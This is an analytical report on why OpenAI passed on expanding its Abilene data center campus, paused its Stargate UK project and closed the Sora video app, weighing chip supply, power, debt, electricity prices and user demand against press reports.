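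OpenAI also had less reason to want newer chips at Abilene. The main advantage of building next to an existing campus is that the new chips can join the old ones in one large training cluster. Chips of different generations are harder to combine efficiently, because the fast ones may have to wait for the slow ones. The new chips also need different buildings. Each of Microsoft's buildings will have more than three times the server power of one of OpenAI's, and Crusoe attributes the design to the density of upcoming hardware. If OpenAI needed a new kind of building for a separate cluster, it could just as well build it at a site where power would arrive sooner.

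Tom's Hardware went too far in concluding that Blackwells at Abilene made no commercial sense. Oracle reported in September 2026 that customers had renewed or bought up expiring GPU capacity at 20% above the old contract prices, and most of those GPUs were at least four years old, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. In that market, OpenAI could surely have found a use for 600 MW of Blackwells in 2027.

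But old chips are expensive mostly because all chips are scarce. Their high price doesn't mean that a customer who could use the same electricity for new chips should choose old ones. Those renewals also happened months after OpenAI's decision, so OpenAI may have underestimated how well older chips would hold their value. Later events fit the timing in Gardizy's account. Oracle expected to deliver its first Vera Rubin systems in the quarter after that September report, while Crusoe does not expect to power the first building on Microsoft's site until mid-2027.

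### The winter outage

Bloomberg and The Information both reported that the Abilene site broke down for days during the winter. Bloomberg reported damage to liquid-cooling equipment in extreme weather, and The Information, according to Cleanview's summary, reported faults in both power and cooling. Altman's comments at a conference in March support the basic story.

Tom's Hardware wrote that the weather had forced "several buildings" offline, but only two were in service that winter, according to Epoch AI's timeline. If anything, the smaller number makes the outage look worse for OpenAI, since losing both buildings would have meant losing everything it had running there.

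Reports differ on whom the outage upset. TechRadar describes damaged relations between OpenAI and Crusoe, while Tom's Hardware describes strain between Oracle and Crusoe but adds that both companies called their cooperation strong. An OpenAI engineer complained to The Information that Crusoe's "fail and iterate" approach "has definitely not been cheap".

The outage probably made OpenAI less patient about the power, but it's hard to see it as the main cause. Bad weather is a poor reason to leave Abilene when OpenAI's next big campus is 20 km away. An unreliable developer would be a reason to switch to another one, but Microsoft was free to go elsewhere and signed with Crusoe that same month. OpenAI's continued use of Crusoe's other buildings is weak evidence that it trusts the developer, because Oracle had already leased them for 15 years.

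### Oracle's debt

Oracle had been worrying investors for months. Fortune (2025) reported that its shares fell 14% in a week in December 2025, leaving them 45% below their September high. Oracle had spent $12 billion on capital projects in one quarter, when analysts expected $8.25 billion, and had raised its spending forecast for the year by $15 billion. By March it reportedly had more than $100 billion of debt, and its free cash flow was negative.

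The expansion would have made this much worse. At the rate Oracle was paying for chips on the first campus, it would have needed another $20–30 billion worth. That gave lenders reason to hesitate, and the Wall Street Journal reported that they were uncomfortable funding more compute for Oracle.

Still, Oracle's debt doesn't explain why OpenAI would prefer other locations. Epoch AI lists Oracle as the future owner of the chips at four of OpenAI's six other American sites, and SoftBank at the other two. If the 600 MW went to another Oracle site, Oracle still had to raise the money for the chips. Its debt would explain the move only if the capacity went to a SoftBank site or was never built elsewhere, or if lenders objected to something specific to Abilene.

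The debt would much better explain why Oracle itself left. If OpenAI had already turned down the expansion and Oracle was trying to keep the land for another customer, Oracle would have been asking banks to fund tens of billions of dollars of extra chips, on top of everything it had promised OpenAI.

Six months later Oracle could still raise money, but it had become more careful about who paid for the hardware. In the quarter it reported that September, it spent $28.45 billion on capital projects and had negative free cash flow of nearly $5.4 billion. It also sold $20 billion of new shares and signed more than $30 billion of cloud contracts that it said would not add to its fundraising plans. Its co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk described arrangements in which customers bring their own hardware. Oracle would have less need for such contracts if it could borrow easily.

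### Who took the site

Nvidia acted first, paying Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space, and then approached Meta about leasing it, Bloomberg reported. Nvidia wanted to keep its competitor AMD's chips out of a site next to its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). The Decoder described the talks with Meta as early-stage, and no deal followed.

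Meta's interest is weak evidence that OpenAI had given up something valuable, though some people read it that way. Nvidia went looking for a tenant and had its own reasons to find one quickly. A $150 million deposit is also tiny next to the tens of billions of dollars of chips that Nvidia or AMD stood to sell there.

Microsoft's interest is much better evidence. On March 24, 18 days after the first report, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had agreed to rent the site after both Oracle and OpenAI walked away from talks, and Crusoe announced the project three days later. A source told Reuters that OpenAI's existing agreements with Oracle had not changed. The existing campus has only a 350 MW power plant, which Oracle has described as a backup to the grid, compared with 900 MW for Microsoft's two buildings. An expansion that needed a new power station was bound to take time, which supports Gardizy's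 explanation.

So the site suited Microsoft, but Microsoft was leasing on different terms. It could have the buildings designed for newer chips from the start, and it had no half-finished campus next door whose chips it wanted to match. It may also have had fewer alternatives that could open by mid-2027. OpenAI already had six other American sites under construction, and it could reasonably turn down a good site if the others were better.

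Skeptics are partly right that Microsoft took the site because it could afford to. Microsoft and Meta had each committed to nearly $50 billion of additional data center leases in their latest quarters, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026). Cleanview reported that Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, put the cost of its data centers at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants but not the chips. The usual range for a building without chips is $9–11 billion. At Lochmiller's price, Microsoft's 900 MW would cost roughly $17 billion to build. A bank would much rather lend that to a developer with Microsoft as its tenant than to one relying on Oracle, which relies on OpenAI.

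Cheaper borrowing explains why Microsoft could take on the expansion when Oracle couldn't. It would explain OpenAI's refusal only if OpenAI had wanted the space and failed to get it funded, but Gardizy's reporting suggests that Oracle pushed for the expansion and OpenAI declined. Oracle's borrowing costs could still have affected OpenAI if Oracle tried to pass them on through the rent, but that would also make OpenAI's other Oracle sites more expensive.

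OpenAI would probably have turned down the expansion in February even if a bank had offered generous terms, because a cheaper loan would not have brought the power any sooner. This conclusion relies heavily on one reporter's unnamed sources and on a statement from an OpenAI executive who had a strong incentive to present the decision as a choice. It would also be much weaker if the 600 MW were never built at another site.

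### The campus in late 2026

Oracle's claim in March that Abilene was on schedule has not held up. Its fact sheet from September 2025 expected the seven remaining buildings to be finished in mid-2026. Less than three weeks after Oracle denied any delay, Crusoe was giving the end of 2026 as the date for the last six. The third and fourth buildings were due in March, according to their permits, and were still not online in June, Cleanview reported. (Epoch AI estimates that they started up in late May.)

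Epoch AI at first overestimated how much of OpenAI's main campus was running. In mid-April it put the figure at 0.6 GW, assuming that four buildings were working. Five days later, after a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW of server power was in use, it cut the estimate to about 0.3 GW of total power, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. By then a grid-powered campus that Amazon had built for Anthropic in Indiana had passed 1 GW, according to Cleanview's analysis of satellite images. With its main campus running late and Anthropic ahead, OpenAI had good reason to care about when power would arrive.

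Work sped up over the summer. Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene in the quarter it reported on September 10, nearly twice as many as in the quarter before. It said OpenAI now had six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of server power. OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra there. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI estimates that they began operating around November 1, based on how long the third building took to begin operating from a similar stage of construction. If that is right, OpenAI now has the whole 1.2 GW campus it was originally promised, a few months late.

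## Why OpenAI paused Stargate UK

OpenAI said it paused Stargate UK because of energy costs and regulation. Because British electricity is expensive, the project might have cost a fifth more to run than the same chips in the United States. But electricity was no cheaper when OpenAI announced the project in September 2025, and the company didn't say which regulation it meant. More likely, Stargate UK was only an option to rent chips, and OpenAI let it lapse when it was time to sign a contract.

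### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI had offered only to explore renting up to 8,000 GPUs at first and perhaps 31,000 later. The Next Web's *OpenAI apparently never visited the site of its flagship UK AI project* (2026) described this as a promise to have 8,000 GPUs deployed by the first quarter of 2026, which is much stronger than OpenAI's wording. That wording could even mean that OpenAI would explore the deal in that quarter and rent the chips later. The announcement named only one site, Cobalt Park, near Newcastle in northeast England. The Next Web adds a second, at nearby Blyth.

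OpenAI wanted the chips so it could run its models in Britain for uses "where jurisdiction matters", such as public services, finance and national security. A bank or a ministry may have to keep its data in the country, but most British users of ChatGPT have no reason to care where the chips are. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology accepted this distinction in *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), writing that "certain AI workloads can and will be serviced offshore".

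So the project depended on finding enough British customers who would pay for local computing. OpenAI's announcement mentions NatWest and Virgin Atlantic as users of its technology, but it doesn't name any customer that wanted to use chips located in the UK.

Neither company gave the project's size in megawatts. Nscale did give one for a separate data center that it announced the same day, for Microsoft, at Loughton on the northeastern edge of London. That site was to hold 23,040 GPUs in 50 MW, or about 2.2 kW per GPU. At that rate, 8,000 GPUs need 17 MW and 31,000 need 67 MW, which is under 6% of the Abilene campus's 1.2 GW. (If the 50 MW covers only the computers, the fairer comparison is with Abilene's 824 MW of server power, and the share is 8%.)

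Some headlines made the project look far bigger than it was. TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* uses a figure that, according to The Next Web, covers a whole package of technology investments from the time of Donald Trump's state visit. OpenAI never published a figure for its own part. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, all 31,000 GPUs and their buildings would cost about $3 billion, or 7% of £31 billion.

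Nscale also announced an "overall commitment" of up to 58,640 GPUs in Britain, but more than half of those were GPUs that OpenAI only had an option to take. The total combined 23,040 for Microsoft, 4,600 for a cloud service run with Nvidia, and all 31,000 covered by OpenAI's option.

### A small bill for OpenAI

At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, owning and running all of Stargate UK would cost about $570 million a year, and the first 8,000 GPUs would cost about $150 million. If OpenAI couldn't pay Oracle $60 billion a year, saving $150 million in Britain wouldn't solve the problem, so the pause is poor evidence either way about whether OpenAI was running out of money.

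OpenAI could still have paused Stargate UK under a general rule against new commitments, small or large. Its failure to sign in Norway fits such a rule, but nobody at the company has described one, and it signed a very large lease in Ohio four months later.

The project was also small enough that OpenAI could have afforded it fairly easily. OpenAI had some reason to go ahead, since the British government was promoting the project and OpenAI counted Britain among its top five markets for paid subscribers, but it evidently didn't think the goodwill was worth $150 million a year.

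### The price of British electricity

The commonly quoted four-to-one ratio between British and American industrial electricity prices is from 2023. Deloitte's *Why Britain pays more for electricity* gives that ratio and reports that British firms also paid about 50% more than German and French firms that year.

More recent official figures confirm that industrial electricity is expensive in Britain, but they don't show how much more it costs than in the United States. Britain had the highest industrial prices in 2024 among the members of the International Energy Agency (a group of mostly rich countries) that supplied data, according to Full Fact's *Does the UK have the ‘most expensive’ electricity in the world?* (2025). The British government's table has left American industrial prices blank since 2021, according to Turver's *UK Industrial Electricity Prices Still Highest*.

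British manufacturers paid an average of 16.8 pence per kilowatt-hour for electricity in the last quarter of 2025, according to the UK government's *Quarterly Energy Prices March 2026* (2026). Non-household customers overall paid an average of 24.14 pence in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *Quarterly Energy Prices June 2026* (2026). A data center would probably pay closer to the manufacturers' price, because large customers usually pay less per unit. The table shows what Stargate UK would pay at each price if it ran around the clock at full size, using about 587,000 megawatt-hours a year.

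| | At the manufacturers' price | At the average for all non-household customers |
|---|---|---|
| Price per kilowatt-hour | 16.8p | 24.14p |
| Yearly bill for 67 MW | £99 million | £142 million |
| Extra cost compared with the US, if British power costs four times as much | £74 million | £106 million |
| Extra cost if it costs three times as much | £66 million | £94 million |
| Largest AI Growth Zone discount in the North East | £8 million | £8 million |

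(Cooling would add up to 30% to the bill, and idle time would take some of that off again. The government says its discounts could save a 500 MW data center £80 million a year. If that refers to the highest discount, £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, the government was assuming that a data center uses about three-quarters of its maximum power. That would almost exactly cancel out the cooling.)

At the four-to-one ratio, electricity for Stargate UK would have cost roughly $100–140 million a year more than for the same chips in the United States. The chips would have cost $2 billion at Epoch AI's estimate for computing hardware, or about $3 billion at the price Oracle was reportedly paying for Abilene. Over five years, the extra electricity would have cost $500–700 million, between a sixth and a third of the price of the chips. It would have added 17–25% to the $570 million annual cost of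 owning and running everything.

That is a larger penalty than one might expect, given that chips make up most of a data center's cost. For ordinary ChatGPT traffic, it would be reason enough not to build in Britain, because OpenAI could run the same model in Texas and send the answers over the internet. But Stargate UK was meant for customers who couldn't use data centers in Texas. Any rival serving these customers from Britain would also have to pay British electricity prices, so OpenAI could have passed much of the extra cost on to them. It would have had trouble doing so only if there were few such customers or they weren't willing to pay much for local computing.

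The timing of price changes also raises doubts about OpenAI's explanation. TechRadar cited "rising energy costs" in its headline, but official average energy prices were falling. Prices for manufacturers fell 7.9% in the year to the last quarter of 2025, and prices for all non-household customers fell 6.2% in the year to the first quarter of 2026.

The government had also improved its offer. In November 2025, two months after the Stargate UK announcement, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised cheaper electricity for data centers in AI Growth Zones. The discount in the North East would be up to £14 per megawatt-hour from April 2027, if Parliament passed the legislation in time, with a review in 2030. The department based its figures on a 500 MW site, so a smaller site might get less. Even the full discount would close only about a tenth of the price gap with the United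 States. Still, OpenAI paused the project after the government promised the discount, having welcomed it before then.

The energy explanation is most plausible if OpenAI was worried about future prices. Britain generates much of its electricity from gas, and Deloitte describes how prices surged after Russia invaded Ukraine. By the time of the pause there was a new conflict in the Middle East, and the government warned in its March report that its figures for household bills did not yet reflect it. Nscale would presumably have wanted OpenAI to sign for several years, and the risk of another surge was a good reason to wait. OpenAI's phrase "the cost of energy" could equally refer to this risk or to Britain's long-standing high prices.

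### The unnamed regulation

OpenAI's statement refers only to "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy". It doesn't name a law, a regulator or a proposal.

Journalists mostly guessed that OpenAI meant copyright. TechRadar noted that OpenAI had given no specifics and said its concerns "could surround" the government's recent U-turn on AI and copyright. The Next Web reported copyright as a reason OpenAI had given, although the statement it quotes doesn't mention the subject.

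The UK government had favored a broad copyright exception that would let AI companies train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. Most respondents to its consultation rejected the idea, artists including Elton John and Dua Lipa campaigned against the proposals, and the government put off legislation. An AI company could reasonably dislike this legal uncertainty.

But the dispute is about training, and Stargate UK was for running models that OpenAI had already trained. The Next Web argues that a data center "creates legal jurisdiction", so a strict British law could expose OpenAI to claims that it wouldn't face at home. This argument has some merit, because if a court decided that a trained model is itself an unlawful copy of the works used to train it, keeping the model on a server in Newcastle would be riskier than keeping it in Texas.

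A strict law could also apply to anyone who sells such a model in Britain, wherever the servers are. OpenAI already has millions of users there, so that kind of law would affect it with or without a data center. Copyright could have been a minor reason for the pause, but that depends on a fairly specific guess about how British law would develop.

"Regulation" might equally have meant the rules on planning and grid connections, which have more to do with the "long-term infrastructure investment" mentioned later in the statement. The government was already trying to change those rules. In its November plan, it acknowledged that planning authorities treated AI data centers like any other development, which slowed decisions. It also called the wait for grid connections the "single biggest blocker" for the zones and proposed reserving capacity for them. Much of this still needed consultations,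 new technical codes or an act of Parliament, so in April 2026 OpenAI could fairly have said that the rules weren't ready.

This is also a guess, and it has the same weakness as the copyright theory. A company that wants a rule changed normally names the rule, especially when it has the government's full attention. OpenAI was vague, which suggests that no single regulation was holding up the project.

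### How little there was to pause

Another explanation is that the project had barely begun. According to The Next Web, the Guardian reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing Stargate UK. The Next Web added that nobody had applied for planning permission for the project at Cobalt Park or started building there.

OpenAI's lack of a site visit matters less than it might seem, because the company had only offered to explore a purchase and had little reason to inspect the land. Nscale was responsible for finding the site.

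The missing planning application is more telling. If the first 8,000 GPUs were really going to be available in early 2026, Nscale needed either space in an existing building or a new one, for which it would have had to apply for planning permission well before then. It may have planned to use an existing building. Nscale is going ahead with a smaller project with BT and Nvidia, which will put up to 14 MW of AI capacity into three existing BT sites.

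The Next Web calls the BT project "a fraction of what Stargate UK had promised", and it is about a fifth the size when compared with 31,000 GPUs. But its 14 MW is enough for roughly 6,500 GPUs at Loughton's 2.2 kW each, or 80% of Stargate UK's first stage. Both projects are meant to provide computing that stays in Britain. So Nscale could supply something close to what OpenAI had first discussed, in existing buildings and at British electricity prices. That counts against the idea that energy costs alone made the first stage impossible.

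An earlier Guardian investigation, in March 2026, covered a site in Loughton that was meant for Microsoft and that Nscale's announcement lists separately from Stargate UK. Nscale had promised Britain's largest AI supercomputer there, but the reporter Aisha Down visited and found a working scaffolding yard with no sign of construction. Nscale had said it had bought the land, but the land records still listed another company as the owner. TechRadar asked whether Stargate UK was "a real project or a paper tiger", citing these findings about the Microsoft site.

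The scaffolding yard is therefore evidence about Nscale. OpenAI may well have hesitated to sign with a young developer that was behind on its first big British site, but other customers were not put off. *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that by October 2026 Nscale had contracts worth more than $103 billion, about 85% of them with Microsoft and Anthropic.

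The Guardian also found that the government had publicized an unsigned £1.9 billion investment contract with Nscale. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology replied that it was "not playing an active role in auditing these commitments". Its totals for private AI investment, including £14 billion in a plan from January 2025, relied on what the companies reported, and The Guardian called the results "phantom investments".

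This helps explain how an option on 8,000 chips became a flagship national project. Announcements for a state visit have to be made by a fixed date, whether or not the deals are ready. The government wanted large numbers, Nscale wanted to look capable of supplying them, and OpenAI could join in without promising to buy anything.

The project was easy to drop because little about it was settled, but OpenAI has turned other loose agreements into firm contracts. The higher price of electricity and the lack of a named customer are probably enough to explain why it didn't do so here, even if it wasn't short of money. OpenAI would have paid about a fifth more for computing that only some British customers needed, from a developer with no finished site.

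### Microsoft's exit from Loughton

Six months after the pause, Microsoft left Nscale's other large British project, in Loughton. The Telegraph had first reported in July that the site's grid connection would not be ready for the planned opening in 2027. Nscale had planning permission by then and expected to get 90 MW eventually. In the meantime, it was talking to Bloom Energy, a Californian company, about fuel cells that make electricity from natural gas, according to The Energy Mag's *Nscale’s £2 Billion UK AI Data Center Reportedly Faces Grid Delay*.

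By late September the likely wait had grown, possibly into the 2030s, according to Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026). Microsoft confirmed on October 19 that it had pulled out. It said the decision "relates to a single site", and Nscale blamed an "unfortunate London-wide grid issue", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026), an AFP report.

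Microsoft's exit from Loughton is good evidence that conditions in Britain can drive away a customer with plenty of money. Microsoft was leasing data centers almost everywhere else, including the sites in Texas and Norway that OpenAI had passed over, so a shortage of cash or a loss of interest in AI is unlikely to explain its departure. If OpenAI had run into the same problem at Cobalt Park, that would be enough to explain the pause.

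It is much weaker evidence for the reason OpenAI gave. Microsoft had agreed to Loughton in September 2025, when British electricity was already among the most expensive in the world, and it left because the power would arrive years late. OpenAI complained about the cost of energy and didn't mention the grid. (The words "such as" in its statement leave room for other conditions, but a wait until the 2030s would have been an excellent excuse, and one would expect OpenAI to use it.)

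The two sites are also at opposite ends of England, so a problem that affects London needn't affect Newcastle. Cobalt Park is in an AI Growth Zone, where the government has promised priority for grid capacity, but that promise may not have helped much by April 2026. The Next Web reported that a grid connection usually takes three to eight years, while constructing a building takes 18–24 months, and noted that designating a zone doesn't add grid capacity.

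OpenAI also stopped at an earlier stage than Microsoft, before it had committed to anything. Microsoft made a commitment, waited while Nscale got planning permission, and left about 13 months later, after the grid operator had given its answer. Loughton shows what might have gone wrong if OpenAI had gone ahead, which makes its caution look wiser in hindsight, but OpenAI made its decision three months before the Telegraph first reported the delay.

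The Next Web reports that Nscale has meanwhile invested €695 million in Portugal to supply 66,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs to a Microsoft campus at Sines. That is more than twice as many GPUs as Stargate UK would have had at its full size. The Next Web attributes the choice of Portugal to cheaper energy and easier planning, which is plausible, but Nscale also had a definite customer there, which it never had for Stargate UK.

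### Reactions and status

The pause embarrassed the Labour government, which had made data centers part of its plan for economic growth. The government called the decision disappointing, according to The Next Web, but its official reply, which Bergen quoted, was more upbeat. A spokesperson said that Britain's AI sector had attracted more than £100 billion of private investment since Labour took office in 2024, and that the government was still working with OpenAI to increase British computing capacity. The £100 billion is hard to interpret, given how the government had compiled its earlier totals. In June, at London Tech Week, the government announced further large pledges, including from AMD and the cloud company Nebius.

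Nscale declined to comment on the pause. After Microsoft's exit, it said it was still committed to Loughton and was looking at other sites in Britain. But of the 58,640 GPUs in its original commitment, 54,040 were for projects whose intended customer had by then paused or pulled out.

OpenAI kept its agreement with the British government to provide ChatGPT and other services for public use, so it didn't lose the government as a customer by giving up the chips. In April it said it would "continue to explore Stargate UK". By October, AFP was reporting that OpenAI had withdrawn from the partnership. Keir Starmer, who had welcomed Nscale's plans as prime minister, had left office by then.

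## Why OpenAI closed the Sora video app

By early 2026 Sora had been losing money and users for months, but OpenAI had kept it open. By March OpenAI also had a new AI model almost ready and needed chips to run it. The chip shortage best explains why OpenAI closed Sora when it did. OpenAI took the chips from Sora because the app was doing poorly.

### What closed and what continued

OpenAI first showed Sora in February 2024 and released it to the public that December. On September 30, 2025, it released a better model, Sora 2, and a phone app where people could put themselves and their friends into short clips and share them. According to Axios, OpenAI said Sora 2 might be "the GPT-3.5 moment for video," referring to the model behind the first version of ChatGPT.

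The March 24 announcement ended the Sora app and website, the API (the interface that lets other companies' software use the model), and a plan to offer video inside ChatGPT. The app and website closed on April 26, and the API was due to close on September 24, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. The API seems to have closed on schedule, because by mid-October 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese news article, described the model as already out of service. Customers with unused Sora credits could spend them on Codex.

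OpenAI kept the research team after closing the app and told it to concentrate on "world simulation", which means training models to predict how objects move and interact. Such models could help robots with physical tasks. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) had already described this as the aim of the team's research. Bill Peebles, who had led Sora, left to start a video company.

### Downloads and users

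Sora got its first million downloads in five days, although it ran only on iPhones and new users needed an invitation. Appfigures and Sensor Tower, which estimate app downloads, disagree about how popular it became but agree that its popularity didn't last. Appfigures estimates that monthly downloads peaked at 3.3 million in November 2025 and fell to 1.1 million in February 2026. Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch* gives most of Appfigures' monthly figures, and *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (Field, 2026) gives Sensor Tower's.

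| Worldwide downloads, in millions | Appfigures | Sensor Tower |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| November | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| December | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| January 2026 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| February | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| March, until the closure announcement | – | 1.1 |

Sora's downloads peaked in November only because OpenAI released an Android version early that month, which accounted for 1.4 million of them. iPhone downloads fell from nearly 2.7 million by the end of October to 1.9 million in November, according to Sherwood News. Seema Shah of Sensor Tower told Field that downloads should have risen as Sora opened in new countries.

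Downloads of a new app nearly always fall once the curious have tried it, so the number of people who kept using it matters more. That number peaked at about a million soon after the launch and then dropped below 500,000, according to data from the analytics firm Similarweb in Jin and Toonkel (2026), in *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, a Wall Street Journal investigation. (*OpenAI Exits Video Generation* describes these as daily users and American Courant as monthly ones. Daily is more likely, given how many people had downloaded the app.)

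### What Sora cost and earned

A chatbot's answer is usually a few hundred words, while a ten-second video at 30 frames a second is 300 pictures. The pictures have to be consistent with one another, so that a person's face or a bouncing ball doesn't change between frames. The model starts from random noise and refines the whole clip over many passes. A Sora clip took minutes to make. Video models are also much more expensive to train than language models.

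Two public estimates of what Sora cost differ by a factor of 15. In the fall of 2025, Forbes put the cost at about $15 million a day, or $5 billion a year. It based this on a guess at how many clips people were making and an estimate by Cantor Fitzgerald analyst Deepak Mathivanan that a ten-second clip could cost OpenAI roughly $1.30. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* noted that the Forbes figure depended on several things that were changing quickly, including the price of chips.

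Jin and Toonkel reported a loss of roughly $1 million a day. Many other articles repeat this figure, but it comes from one unnamed person familiar with the matter, and OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. It is still a better estimate than Forbes', because that person had probably seen internal figures. It also fits Mathivanan's price of $1.30 per clip, at which $1 million pays for about 770,000 clips a day, or one or two for each of Sora's remaining users. Forbes' total would require more than 11 million clips a day, which seems too many for an app with a million users at its peak.

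Sora's sales covered almost none of this. Users spent $540,000 in the app in December and $367,000 in January, according to Appfigures' estimates in ContentGrip's *OpenAI’s Sora app hits a wall after early success*. The total of $1.4 million that users had spent in the app by then would have covered less than a day and a half of losses at the Journal's figure.

However, Appfigures' estimates leave out most of Sora's revenue, which came from ChatGPT subscriptions that cost $20 or $200 a month and included a more generous version of Sora. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people subscribed for the video. But free users could make about five clips a day. At $1.30 a clip, a free user who made that many every day would have cost OpenAI nearly $200 a month, about the price of its most expensive subscription. Peebles wrote in October 2025 that the economics were "completely unsustainable".

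### The Disney deal

Disney's involvement made the closure more embarrassing. On December 11, 2025, Disney announced that it would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and, under a three-year license, let Sora's users make videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars. Disney would show a selection of the videos on Disney+ and become a major OpenAI customer, giving ChatGPT to its employees. OpenAI would pay no cash fee for the characters. Bloomberg reported that the deal was entirely in stock warrants, or rights to buy shares at a set price.

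The license also gave OpenAI a way out of a copyright fight. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies must either filter out characters like Darth Vader or get permission to show them. Disney had sent Google a letter the day before, accusing it of infringing Disney's copyrights "on a massive scale".

OpenAI and Disney were still working together on Sora when OpenAI ended it. In February Disney's chief executive, Bob Iger, told investors that Sora videos would soon appear on Disney+. OpenAI was also testing a business version of Sora that Disney expected to start using for marketing and special effects that spring. According to a Reuters report that CGTN (2026) carried, teams from both companies met about a Sora project on the evening of March 23, and the Disney team learned 30 minutes after the meeting that OpenAI was dropping Sora.

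Jin and Toonkel wrote that many Disney executives learned of the shutdown less than an hour before Tuesday's public announcement. Both accounts can be right if OpenAI told the project team first. Altman later said on a podcast that he had called Disney's new chief executive, Josh D'Amaro, himself and had felt "terrible" (Ace, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Felt ‘Terrible’ Telling Josh D’Amaro About Sora Shutdown*). Altman said D'Amaro replied, "I get it."

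OpenAI could leave abruptly because its deal with Disney wasn't final. The original statement had called the agreement "subject to the negotiation of definitive agreements", according to *Disney cancels $1 billion OpenAI partnership amid Sora shutdown plans*. The companies never completed it, and no money changed hands. Disney's position was much like Nscale's in Britain in that respect. Disney said it respected OpenAI's decision, and was soon talking to more than a dozen other companies about AI tools.

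### Demand, chips and money

Lack of demand, the most obvious explanation, partly explains the closure. Sora had lost half its users and was no longer technically ahead of its rivals. In the spring of 2026, its best version ranked 19th on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's leaderboard of video models. Trevor Harries-Jones, a board member at a nonprofit whose platform offers many video models, told Field that people switch easily between them and that Sora wasn't winning at anything.

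But weak demand for the app is a poor reason to cancel video in ChatGPT, which had a far larger audience, or the business version that Disney was waiting for. More users would also have increased the losses, since most paid nothing. The numbers had been bad since December, yet OpenAI kept improving the product. It added longer clips and sharper video to the API on March 12 and an editor to the app on March 19, according to TechInformed (2026). On March 23 it published new safety rules for Sora.

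The chip explanation fits the timing better. OpenAI was weeks from finishing a model code-named Spud, and it needed computing power for the coding and business products that would use the model. Heath (2026), who was at OpenAI's offices that day, gave the same reason for the closure in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*. The Sora team was also about to start training a new model for video in ChatGPT, so OpenAI had to decide in March whether to give video even more chips. It canceled the new model after working out the cost.

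When chips are scarce, it can make sense to close even a profitable product. Suppose a company rents 1,000 chips for $50,000 a day and can't get any more. Using them for video brings in $60,000 a day, for a profit of $10,000, while using them for coding brings in $100,000, for a profit of $50,000. Keeping the video product costs the company $40,000 a day in lost profit, though its accounts show video making money. Economists call this an opportunity cost. If the company could rent another 1,000 chips at the same price, it would run both products and make $60,000 a day.

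Sora was losing money, so OpenAI had a reason to close the free app even if it had chips to spare. The chip shortage would explain why OpenAI gave up video altogether, including versions that might have paid for themselves, such as the API and the business version.

The number of chips involved was probably large enough to matter. A loss of $1 million a day is $365 million a year. If nearly all of that was the cost of computing, then at Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, Sora was using about 43 MW of server power. That is a little under half of one Abilene building, or around 20,000 GPUs, compared with the 8,000 that OpenAI had discussed for the first stage of Stargate UK. (The real number may be lower, because OpenAI mostly rents its chips and pays the owner's profit too.)

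Some details fit the chip explanation less well. OpenAI left the API open for six months after the announcement, which a company desperate for chips would be unlikely to do, though developers may have needed the time, and they paid for their videos. Executives had also been debating Sora's future for a while, according to CGTN, so the new features in March may only mean that the Sora team didn't know what was coming. The news surprised some of its members. A chip shortage is also a more flattering reason for a company to give than a failed product.

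Money is harder to separate from chips as a reason, since chips were most of Sora's cost. Jin and Toonkel reported that executives began to look at Sora more critically as OpenAI tightened its spending before the IPO, so concern about money probably led them to consider cutting it. It's much less likely that OpenAI couldn't afford to keep it. Disney's $1 billion would have covered 1,000 days of losses, nearly the whole three years of the license. OpenAI gave up that money, and on the day it announced the closure it raised another $10 billion from other investors.

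OpenAI's use of the freed chips and researchers is also evidence against a cash shortage. Heath and the Journal both report that it moved the chips to other products rather than giving them up. It moved the researchers to robotics, which Altman described to staff as a longer-term bet. A company trying to save cash would more likely have let the researchers go.

### Deepfakes and copyright

During Sora's six months, users made fake videos of dead celebrities, including Michael Jackson and Martin Luther King Jr., and OpenAI restricted such videos only after families and an actors' union protested, according to AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026). Advocacy groups also warned about realistic deepfakes and sexual or other images made without people's consent. AP reported these complaints alongside the closure but didn't say they caused it.

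Other reports came closer to linking the complaints to the closure. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* lists copyright problems and worries about OpenAI's brand among the things that made Sora a liability. But the article was summarizing the Journal's investigation, which describes employees raising the worries about brand and safety when the app launched, not when it closed. A commentator quoted by IBC gave the opinion that the risk of deepfakes had helped end the Disney deal. No report cites anyone inside OpenAI who gave the complaints as a reason for closing Sora.

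That angered Sam Gregory, who runs Witness, a nonprofit that campaigns against deceptive AI. He told Field that things seem to change only for business reasons and not because of real harm. Copyright may have mattered indirectly. Heath reported that OpenAI had run into "many brick walls" in seeking other content deals for Sora, and an app that can't legally show most famous characters is worth less. But OpenAI closed Sora just after getting permission from the studio whose characters people most wanted.

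### Talks to bring Sora back

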